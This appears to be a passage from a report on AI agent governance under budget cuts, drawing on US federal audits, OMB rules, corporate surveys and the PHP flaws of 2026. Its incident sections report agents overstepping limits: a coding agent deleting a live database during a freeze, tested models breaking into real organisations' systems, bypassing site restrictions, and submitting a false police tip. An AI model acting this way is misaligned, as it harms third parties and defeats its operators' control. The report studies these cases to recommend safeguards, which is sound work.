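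GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025. The agency did not have to publish 65 because they were research projects or too sensitive. The other 61 match the number in the Treasury's public inventory, which was up from 49 a year earlier, FedScoop reported. These counts cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many uses are agents.

GAO found that the IRS planned to use more AI but had not identified the skills it would need or made a plan to fill the gaps. Over a quarter of the AI uses in the agency's inventory had no stated benefit. The inventory also left out several AI tools that contractors provided to help build criminal cases. That omission could matter more than the missing benefit statements, because officials who rely on the inventory to decide what to review would not review those tools.

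Accounting reporter Cohn (2026) wrote in September, in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, that the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. So an agency that was short of staff and adopting AI quickly was missing at least one pre-launch check.

Monitoring was also weak in at least one case, a chatbot the IRS uses to help collect overdue taxes. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* summarises the inspector general's review of it. Managers had no performance measures for the chatbot and did not check the accuracy of the reports they relied on. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows only three. A careful reader would have noticed the mistake. This inattention may well predate the cuts.

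The IRS's written governance policy, however, is thorough. It requires independent reviews of all the agency's high-impact AI and central tracking of any waivers. The inventory gaps and unassessed risks suggest that the agency lacks the staff to follow the policy or has not made it a priority. This fits the threat-rigidity idea that some checks survive only on paper. But none of these audits compares the IRS before and after the cuts, so we can't tell how many of the gaps are new.

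### Other agencies

The Social Security Administration set out in February 2025 to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000, and put an AI agent on its national phone line the same year. The Department of Veterans Affairs expected to lose nearly 30,000 staff by the end of September 2025. In January 2026, the department's inspector general warned that its health service had no formal process for tracking risks to patients from the AI chat tools that clinicians were using.

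At Veterans Affairs (VA), too, the weakness may be older than the cuts. GAO put VA health care on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2015, partly because of trouble with big IT projects, and added VA purchasing in 2019.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which made the pandemic loans, was failing to publish required AI inventories before the cuts. GAO found that it published none of those the law required for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk. It published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses that officials said were still in early development. In September the agency's inspector general called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

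The most direct evidence that budget cuts are removing a check comes from Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture. He told a conference in October 2026 that it was "untenable" to keep a person involved in every AI task, because the department no longer had the staff or contractors. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) describes his alternative, in which agents would have minimal privileges and a narrow role, on networks that the department had already analysed and was monitoring continuously.

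Rojas's substitutes are real checks. An agent that can't reach the payment system can't make a wrong payment, even if nobody is watching. But neither least privilege nor monitoring would catch a decision that is within the agent's permissions but wrong about a particular person, as Robodebt's debt notices were. The substitutes therefore work better for an agent that sorts log files than for one that decides who gets a grant.

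He was also giving his own view, and he did not name any agent already running without a reviewer. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that he wanted people to stay involved.

### What the budget office requires

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. Its current rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21. OMB wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and told them to remove needless bureaucracy, but it kept a set of minimum practices for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services, or on things like critical infrastructure. An agency using such AI must:

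1. test it before launch, in ways that reflect real use;
2. write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk;
3. monitor it for faults and harm, with periodic human review where feasible;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight that suits the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
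6. give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal;
7. let users and the public give feedback.

These practices cover testing, risk assessment, approval and monitoring. They are weaker on human review, because the memo does not require a person to examine each decision before it takes effect. The review in the sixth practice comes after the decision, as it did for people who appealed against Robodebt.

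The list leaves out access control because agencies handle it through the security authorisation required for all federal IT. Whether an agent has its own account with narrow permissions therefore depends mostly on the security staff.

An agency can legitimately avoid some or all of the practices. Its chief AI officer can issue a waiver after a written risk assessment, but only if following the practice would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. Lack of money is not a ground for a waiver, though an agency with too few staff could argue that a check would seriously impede those operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

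The agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact. A program that summarises documents for a clerk may fall outside the definition because the clerk makes the decision. Since the definition is about decisions, it may also miss agents that are dangerous because of what they can access. An agent that maintains servers might do a great deal of damage without deciding anything about a taxpayer. At the IRS, at least 16 of the public AI uses involved IT, and the Treasury rated only one of them high-impact.

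### How far agencies had complied

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table shows some of the results.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short; lists one high-impact use |
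| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses; withdrew or retired four others |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review and finished monitoring plans |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
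| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had not published an updated inventory |

Agencies hardly used waivers. The reporters found one in use at the Energy Department, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact. If budget pressure caused the missing reviews and late inventories, agencies didn't say so in waivers, which makes these lapses harder to track.

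Reclassification was more common, and some of it was probably justified. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products, which staff mostly use as general assistants. Reclassification is a problem only if an agency does it to avoid required checks, and a public inventory doesn't contain enough information to tell whether that happened.

A completed form is also weak evidence that an agency did the check. Veterans Affairs had the best record on paper, with 810 completed fields across 90 uses, some of which help doctors read breast exams and colonoscopy results. An auditor would need to look at the tests themselves to judge their quality.

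Lack of time is a poor excuse for the agencies that missed the deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, pointed out to FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, when the previous administration issued its own version. Homeland Security had a better excuse than most because a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. Reporters did not establish whether a lack of staff made any agency late.

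GAO concluded that agencies needed more guidance from OMB on privacy, and that without it they were more likely to disclose sensitive data when using AI.

Audits would normally reveal such gaps, but the auditors have lost staff too. The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, and the offices are publishing fewer reports (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). Auditors also depend on agencies to cooperate. When GAO examined how agencies had protected data during the work of the Department of Government Efficiency, four gave it incomplete information and two did not engage (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*). So if audits produce fewer critical findings over the next few years, that would not show that federal AI had become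 safer.

### What companies say about their agents

Companies don't have to publish AI inventories, so most evidence about their AI use comes from surveys, often paid for by firms that sell security products. SailPoint, which sells software for managing access, commissioned a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals responsible for security. Of these, 82% said their organisations used AI agents, but only 44% said they had policies for securing them. Four in five said their agents had done something unintended, such as opening a system they were not supposed to use.

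SailPoint benefits if companies worry about agents, and "unintended" can cover anything from a trivial mistake to a serious leak. The figures are still a rough sign that companies often deploy agents before writing rules for them, but they don't show whether companies under budget pressure do this more often.

IBM, which sells security services, publishes a yearly study of data breaches with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The 2025 edition covers 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% (about 78) reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group (about 76) lacked proper access controls for AI.

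The 97% figure alone doesn't show that the missing controls contributed to AI breaches. Organisations that suffered no AI breach may have lacked those controls just as often, and IBM's study can't rule this out because every organisation in it had suffered some kind of breach.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The staff union said that calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised, admitting that it had not properly considered all the relevant factors. Its mistake was like Canada's with its pay advisors, but the bank could correct it within weeks because not all the staff had left. The mistake was a failure of planning, and there is no sign that it caused a security problem.

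### Incidents with agents

For each known incident, the useful questions are whether the agent had more access than it needed, whether anyone reviewed its actions, and whether cost-cutting contributed.

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was testing it. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing during a freeze, but its permissions still allowed changes. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. Lemkin was experimenting with a new way of building software, and nothing suggests that a budget cut removed a check.

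The following month criminals stole digital keys belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. The keys gave access to customer records in other systems, including the sales database Salesforce, and the criminals used them to copy data from hundreds of companies. The agent did nothing wrong, but its access was valuable to thieves, which is a reason to keep such access narrow and replace keys often. Public accounts do not link this theft to cost-cutting either.

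The best-documented incidents come from the AI developers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were supposed to attack a practice target, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests with it, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

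The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. One of them uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with released products, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

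Anthropic began looking for such cases only after its rival OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. It needed other layers, such as clear limits in the instructions, a procedure for confirming that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene immediately. Without the overlapping layers that Rasmussen described, a single mistake was enough to let the models out.

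In October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its models, this time on real websites during tests and internal use. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions to get public data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these actions less severe than the earlier ones.

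On 18 July, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a tip form, claiming that it might have information about a killing, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Nobody reviewed the tip before the model submitted it. The site marked it as spam and did not pass it on to detectives.

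The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the 7 October date. Anthropic may have spent some of that time investigating after it noticed the tip, but a person checking the model's actions on the day would have seen it at once. If the site had not filtered the tip out, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead.

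Anthropic is among the best-funded AI companies, and its accounts of these incidents do not mention saving money. They show that an organisation can have weak monitoring without any budget pressure. Time pressure is harder to rule out, since AI companies compete to release models quickly. Money may still matter, because an agency with too few people to read its logs would be less likely to find and report such incidents. OpenAI, another rich company, disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in September.

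### Organisations that kept or added checks

Anthropic added checks after the incidents, when the need was obvious, as it was at the Indonesian bank after its ransomware attack. It stopped outside security tests of unreleased models for a time, briefly paused its own, and added the missing layers of checks. After the October report, it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

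Some federal agencies also kept checks despite the cuts. Labor, NASA and Veterans Affairs all reported stopping or withdrawing AI that did not meet the rules, even though they lost whatever time the tools were saving. Veterans Affairs and the IRS both lost many staff, but Veterans Affairs completed its paperwork while the IRS had not assessed some risks. Budget cuts alone therefore can't explain which agencies fell behind.

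At the October conference, officials from other agencies described similar precautions. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, allows only specific AI models and monitors them continuously. An official at the National Institutes of Health said it was building ways to enforce AI policies before use spread too far. These are officials' accounts of their own work, and no auditor has confirmed them.

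### Did AI cause the November 2026 outages?

A series of technology failures in November 2026 led many people to suspect AI. Microsoft's email and workplace services went down on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency all had failures the following week.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack. This does not rule out AI agents, which could in principle cause an outage without an attack. Microsoft was the only company reported to have ruled out AI or agents as a cause. It traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing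 in the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update.

There is no evidence that an AI agent caused any of these outages, and most have an ordinary explanation, so they can't be counted as failures of agents deployed to save money.

AI had an indirect role in at least one outage. Researchers had used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were rushing to install the repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems had failed to restart after this patching, but the NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, the outage was a side effect of rushing a security repair for fear that criminals would use the flaws first. Grantham-Philips and colleagues don't report whether the NSA had tested the patches before installing them.

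### Can anyone calculate an incident rate?

Nobody can yet calculate an incident rate for AI agents in ordinary use, because there is no full count of agents or their actions and most organisations have no duty to report incidents. Federal inventories are the closest thing to a count, but they list uses of AI, and a single use could be a chatbot that answers ten questions a day or an agent that takes a million actions.

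Anthropic's reviews of its own records come closer, but the incident rate depends heavily on the denominator. The July review covered more than 141,000 runs of the company's security tests and found that models had broken into three organisations, or one for every 47,000 runs. The later search covered 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or one for every 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the two reviews largely concern the same events.

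Neither figure applies to an agent at a tax office. In the tests, Anthropic had asked the models to hack and had turned off their safeguards, which would raise the rate. But reviewers can miss incidents in transcripts, and neither count includes the October cases, such as the false police tip, because those were not break-ins of the same kind.

Even a reliable rate for deployed agents would not show the effect of budget pressure without a comparison group of similar organisations that had not cut staff. The federal government could collect some of the figures, since it already knows how many staff each agency has lost and requires a yearly list of AI uses. Adding the number of agents, their permissions and any incidents to that list would supply most of the missing data.

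## Which checks can wait when an agent is deployed to save money?

A manager who has to cut costs this year can't wait until someone knows how often agents fail, but she can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of launching early. Suppose an agent would save her organisation $40,000 a month and a proper check would take two months. Waiting for the check would cost the organisation $80,000 in savings.

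Launching before the check is finished also adds to the expected loss from incidents. Suppose the chance of a $2 million incident each year is 2% for a checked agent and 8% for an unchecked one. Running the agent unchecked then adds $120,000 a year to the expected loss, or $10,000 a month. After eight months the added loss reaches $80,000, as much as waiting would have cost, so launching first saves money only if staff finish the check within eight months.

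| Staff finish the check | Savings from not waiting | Extra expected loss | Result of launching first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months after launch | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 better |
| 8 months after launch | $80,000 | $80,000 | No difference |
| 20 months after launch | $80,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 worse |

The figures are invented, but a delay of 20 months is plausible, given how long parts of the US Defense Department kept unused accounts open after April 2020. Based on these figures, an organisation that reliably does its postponed checks could reasonably launch before doing them. One with a long list of overdue repairs should expect a result closer to the bottom row.

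### What the sum leaves out

The $2 million covers only the organisation's own losses. In Robodebt, much of the harm fell on the people who received false debts. If an incident in the example also cost outsiders $3 million, the extra expected loss would be $25,000 a month, and the eight months would shrink to just over three. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, similarly argues that official advice leaves the victims of AI incidents exposed.

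The calculation also assumes that all incidents are the same size. Suppose that skipping the check adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $200 million disaster. This adds $200,000 a year to the expected loss, more than the ordinary incidents do, and cuts the eight months to three. Most managers will never see such a disaster, so they won't learn from experience to allow for it. Expected loss is also a poor guide for an organisation that a single loss would bankrupt.

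The biggest gap is that nobody knows the true values of the 2% and the 8%. The manager can instead work out how much added risk would cancel the savings. If she thinks her staff would take a year to finish the check, launching first saves money only if the missing check adds less than four percentage points to the yearly risk, because 4% of $2 million is $80,000. She still has to guess, but she and her security staff can more easily debate whether the true number is above or below four than agree on an exact figure. The savings are a guess too, as Canada found with Phoenix.

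### The PHP fixes of October 2026

In the example, the organisation loses only money while it waits. Sometimes the delay itself is dangerous, as it was with PHP, which about 70% of websites use.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a delayed security fix. In 2024, a developer fixing faults from a security audit found the first signs that PHP could corrupt its own memory if it ran out of memory at the wrong moment. Nobody yet knew how to turn this into an attack. The security team worked on several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, so work stalled and restarted over months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

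On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that an outsider could use the flaw to run commands on other people's servers, and OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). The developers kept the flaw secret for about ten weeks while they fixed it, and arranged for the biggest web hosts to get the fix first.

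The secret became public on 20 October, a day before the release, but somebody probably knew it earlier. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates mass activity to shortly after the release.

The ten weeks of secrecy allowed time for a repair and gave the large hosts a head start, whereas the earlier stalling achieved nothing. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the secrecy with preventing a first wave of mass break-ins but warns that millions of sites and servers still lacked the fix. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The mild outcome is not enough to tell, because the rush to install the fix may have prevented worse damage.

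*Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that security agencies told website owners that week to install the fix or take their systems offline. Testing the fix first reduces the risk of breaking the site but leaves it vulnerable for longer.

Suppose an untested fix has a 5% chance of breaking an online shop, which would cost $20,000. Installing it now has an expected cost of $1,000. Testing it first would take a week, and each day without the fix carries a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost $200,000. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of about $14,000, so the shop should install the fix at once. If the daily chance of a break-in were only 0.01%, waiting would have an expected cost of about $140, and the shop should test first.

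PHP's developers made much the same distinction. Two days after the emergency became public, they disclosed another serious flaw that attackers could use only on sites with an unusual combination of settings and code. They left the repair for the regular November update and recommended switching off one feature until then, according to Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026).

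Hurried repairs carry risk. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November update also had to correct an incomplete fix from October. Hurried patching may also have caused the National Security Agency's outage that month.

Operators still had work to do after installing the fix. *After Black October* (Lojo, 2026) lists checking that the fix took effect, investigating earlier attack attempts and reviewing settings. The investigation matters because the update closes the hole but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the fix. They could have avoided some of this delay by listing their software beforehand.

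Deploying an agent to save money is rarely this urgent. A tax office doesn't give criminals a way in by continuing to send its own reminders, so it can't use an emergency like PHP's to justify launching an agent without checks.

### Checks to finish before launch

The best test of whether a check can wait is whether doing it late would repair what went wrong in the meantime, and for six checks it mostly wouldn't.

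**Limited permissions** come first because narrowing an agent's access later can't undo a leak or restore records the agent has destroyed. Replit's coding agent could delete a live database only because its permissions allowed it. Wide access is also expensive to withdraw once people have built their work around it, as the Swedish Transport Agency discovered.

The agent also needs **its own account**, because if it shares an employee's, nobody may be able to tell afterwards which of them did what. A separate account also lets staff shut out the agent without locking out a colleague, which would help after a theft like the one at Drift.

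**Logging** can't wait because nobody can recreate a record that the system never made, as the Illinois unemployment department found after its data leak.

Staff need **a way to stop the agent**, permission to use it, and enough colleagues to do the work by hand afterwards. Canada could not go back from its Phoenix pay system because it had too few pay advisors left, whereas the Commonwealth Bank of Australia still had enough staff to reverse its decision.

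The organisation should confirm **a legal basis** because a later opinion can't make earlier decisions lawful, as Australia learned from Robodebt.

Finally, **human review of decisions about people** has to start on the first day if the agent can refuse a benefit, accuse someone or take their money. Someone who wins an appeal can get the money back, but may have lost their home while waiting for it. The reviewer also needs the evidence and enough time to read it, or the review may fail as often as Michigan's did.

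These checks can take less than two months. Creating an account with limited permissions and turning on its logs may take an afternoon. Legal advice and human review take longer, but an agent that only sorts the organisation's own log files needs little of either.

### Checks that can follow a small start

Part of the accuracy testing can wait until the agent is running, because staff can't foresee every odd case and need real ones to test on. A full study of whether the agent saves money and training for staff who won't use it yet can also wait, as can a detailed review of the supplier if the agent handles no sensitive data.

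Checks can wait only if the deployment starts small and its actions can be undone. The tax office could let its agent draft reminders for one district and have a clerk send them, since a sent email can't be recalled. Many US states limited their losses in a similar way when they paid only the minimum unemployment benefit until claimants sent proof of income.

Starting small also gives the manager who wants the savings a reason to get the check finished. Launched at full scale, the agent in the example saves $40,000 a month whether or not anyone finishes the check. At a tenth of that scale it saves only $4,000, so the organisation forgoes $36,000 for each month the check takes.

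Every postponed check needs a due date, because without one nobody can say it is late. The US Office of Personnel Management's list of repairs lacked such dates. Each check also needs a named owner who hands it over before leaving, which matters at an agency such as the Internal Revenue Service, where most executives left within about a year.

The exemption should also expire automatically, because busy administrators keep the default settings, as CISA's warnings about Office 365 showed. The simplest method is to give the agent's account an end date, so that it stops working unless someone renews it.

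Expiry could disrupt a service that people rely on if an agent stops because somebody forgot a form. Warnings a few weeks ahead would help, as would restricting the agent to drafts instead of shutting it off. When the check happens, staff should also apply it to the agent's past work. Some states failed to do this with claims they had approved before their identity checks began.

### What governments advise

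The official advice mostly agrees with this order. On 1 May 2026 CISA announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, a guide it wrote with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). Two of its recommendations are to build in security controls from the outset and to deploy in stages, starting with lower-risk tasks, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

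In a passage of the guide quoted by the AI vendor TinyFish, the agencies also tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". An organisation following that advice would accept the $80,000 loss in the example, at least until methods of testing agents improve.

The guide is stricter than the order above in one respect. According to a summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026), organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Under that rule, a tax office probably couldn't let an agent use taxpayers' records, even if a clerk approved each step. The rule would prevent a lot of harm, but agencies that have lost a quarter of their staff may ignore it.

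NIST has concentrated on identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with principles for managing agents' identities. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

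After the summer's incidents at AI companies, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. They include technical controls, monitoring, keeping evidence and shutting agents down. Organisations should verify that an agent is contained before letting it resume after an incident, and should also test the monitors themselves. That advice could have helped the Internal Revenue Service with its chatbot reports.

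The ten practices deal with agents that escape control, so none of them covers whether the agent's task is lawful or whether a person reviews its decisions. Robodebt's software never escaped control. For legality and human review, a federal agency has to look to its lawyers and the budget office's 2025 memo. The memo lets human review come after the decision, and its waivers run for a year before renewal, longer than the eight months in the example.

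### Can small organisations afford this?

A charity with six employees can't spread the cost of a check over thousands of cases the way a large bank can. If an agent would save the charity $1,000 a month and a consultant charges $30,000 to review the agent, the savings would take two and a half years to cover the fee. The charity will probably skip either the review or the agent, and without the agent, staff may be too busy to answer people who need help.

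Some of the first checks are cheap because they only involve changing settings, as they did in Office 365. A small organisation also needs fewer checks if it gives the agent less to do. If the charity can't pay someone to review grant decisions, it can still use an agent to draft letters or sort invoices, where mistakes are easier to spot and correct.

Suppliers can do some of the work once for all their customers, for example by selling agents with narrow permissions and logging already switched on. Customers then depend on the supplier, as Drift's customers did, but for most small organisations this is still better than trying to do everything themselves.

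A small team can keep human review while using AI to save time, as PHP's security team does. The team is made up of volunteers and contractors, and Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that no report gets a verdict until one of them has read it and tried to reproduce it. Since July the team has dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation adds that AI helps to group and validate reports, but a person makes every decision. But the same team took two years to fix a serious flaw, partly for lack of resources, and it depended on outside money and audits to find out how serious the flaw was.

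The objection is therefore strongest for work that needs an expert, such as legal advice or an independent security test. A small organisation that can't pay for those should keep its agent away from decisions and data that require them. Otherwise the people affected bear the risk so that the organisation can save money.

### How agents differ from earlier technology

Agents act fast, so errors accumulate between checks. A weekly review would cover 200 decisions by a clerk who decides 40 cases a day, but 20,000 by an agent that decides 4,000 a day. Ordinary software can also make errors at this scale, as Robodebt showed, but an agent can work quickly through tasks that used to need separate programs, such as reading a letter, searching a database and writing a reply.

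An organisation can also copy an agent at little cost. Ten clerks make different mistakes and may notice each other's, but ten copies of an agent are likely to share a weakness. Copying can also turn a small trial into a large one without anyone approving the change. An exemption should therefore limit the number of copies and cases as well as how long it lasts. It should also lapse if the supplier changes the underlying model, because the earlier tests covered a different one.

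The most important difference is that an agent may work around a restriction. Anthropic's models did this on real websites, whereas Michigan's fraud software never looked for another route when blocked. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for when an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. This risk is another reason to rely on narrow permissions instead of instructions, and testers should try blocking the agent to see what it does.

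In other ways agents are easier to check than people. The software around an agent can record every request it makes, while nobody records a clerk's every thought or phone call. Someone still has to read the records, though software can search them for suspicious patterns. Staff can remove an agent's access in seconds, and they don't need to check its past in a foreign police register, as Sweden needed to with its technicians.

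An examiner can also repeat a test on an agent as often as they like. For example, they can give it the same claim a hundred times, changing only the claimant's nationality, and count how often the answer changes. A clerk would soon notice and behave differently. Agents may also recognise a test, so good results don't guarantee the same behaviour on live cases, but the examiner can make the test cases look much like real ones.

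Staff can also run an agent on last year's cases, where they already know the right answers, without letting it contact anyone. If Australian officials had done this with Robodebt, using cases where they had payslips, they would have seen the false debts before sending a letter. An agent could get through a year of old cases in a few days, although people would need longer to examine the answers that didn't match. If that cut the two-month check in the example to two weeks, waiting would cost about $20,000 instead of $80,000, and launching first would pay off only if staff finished the check within two months.
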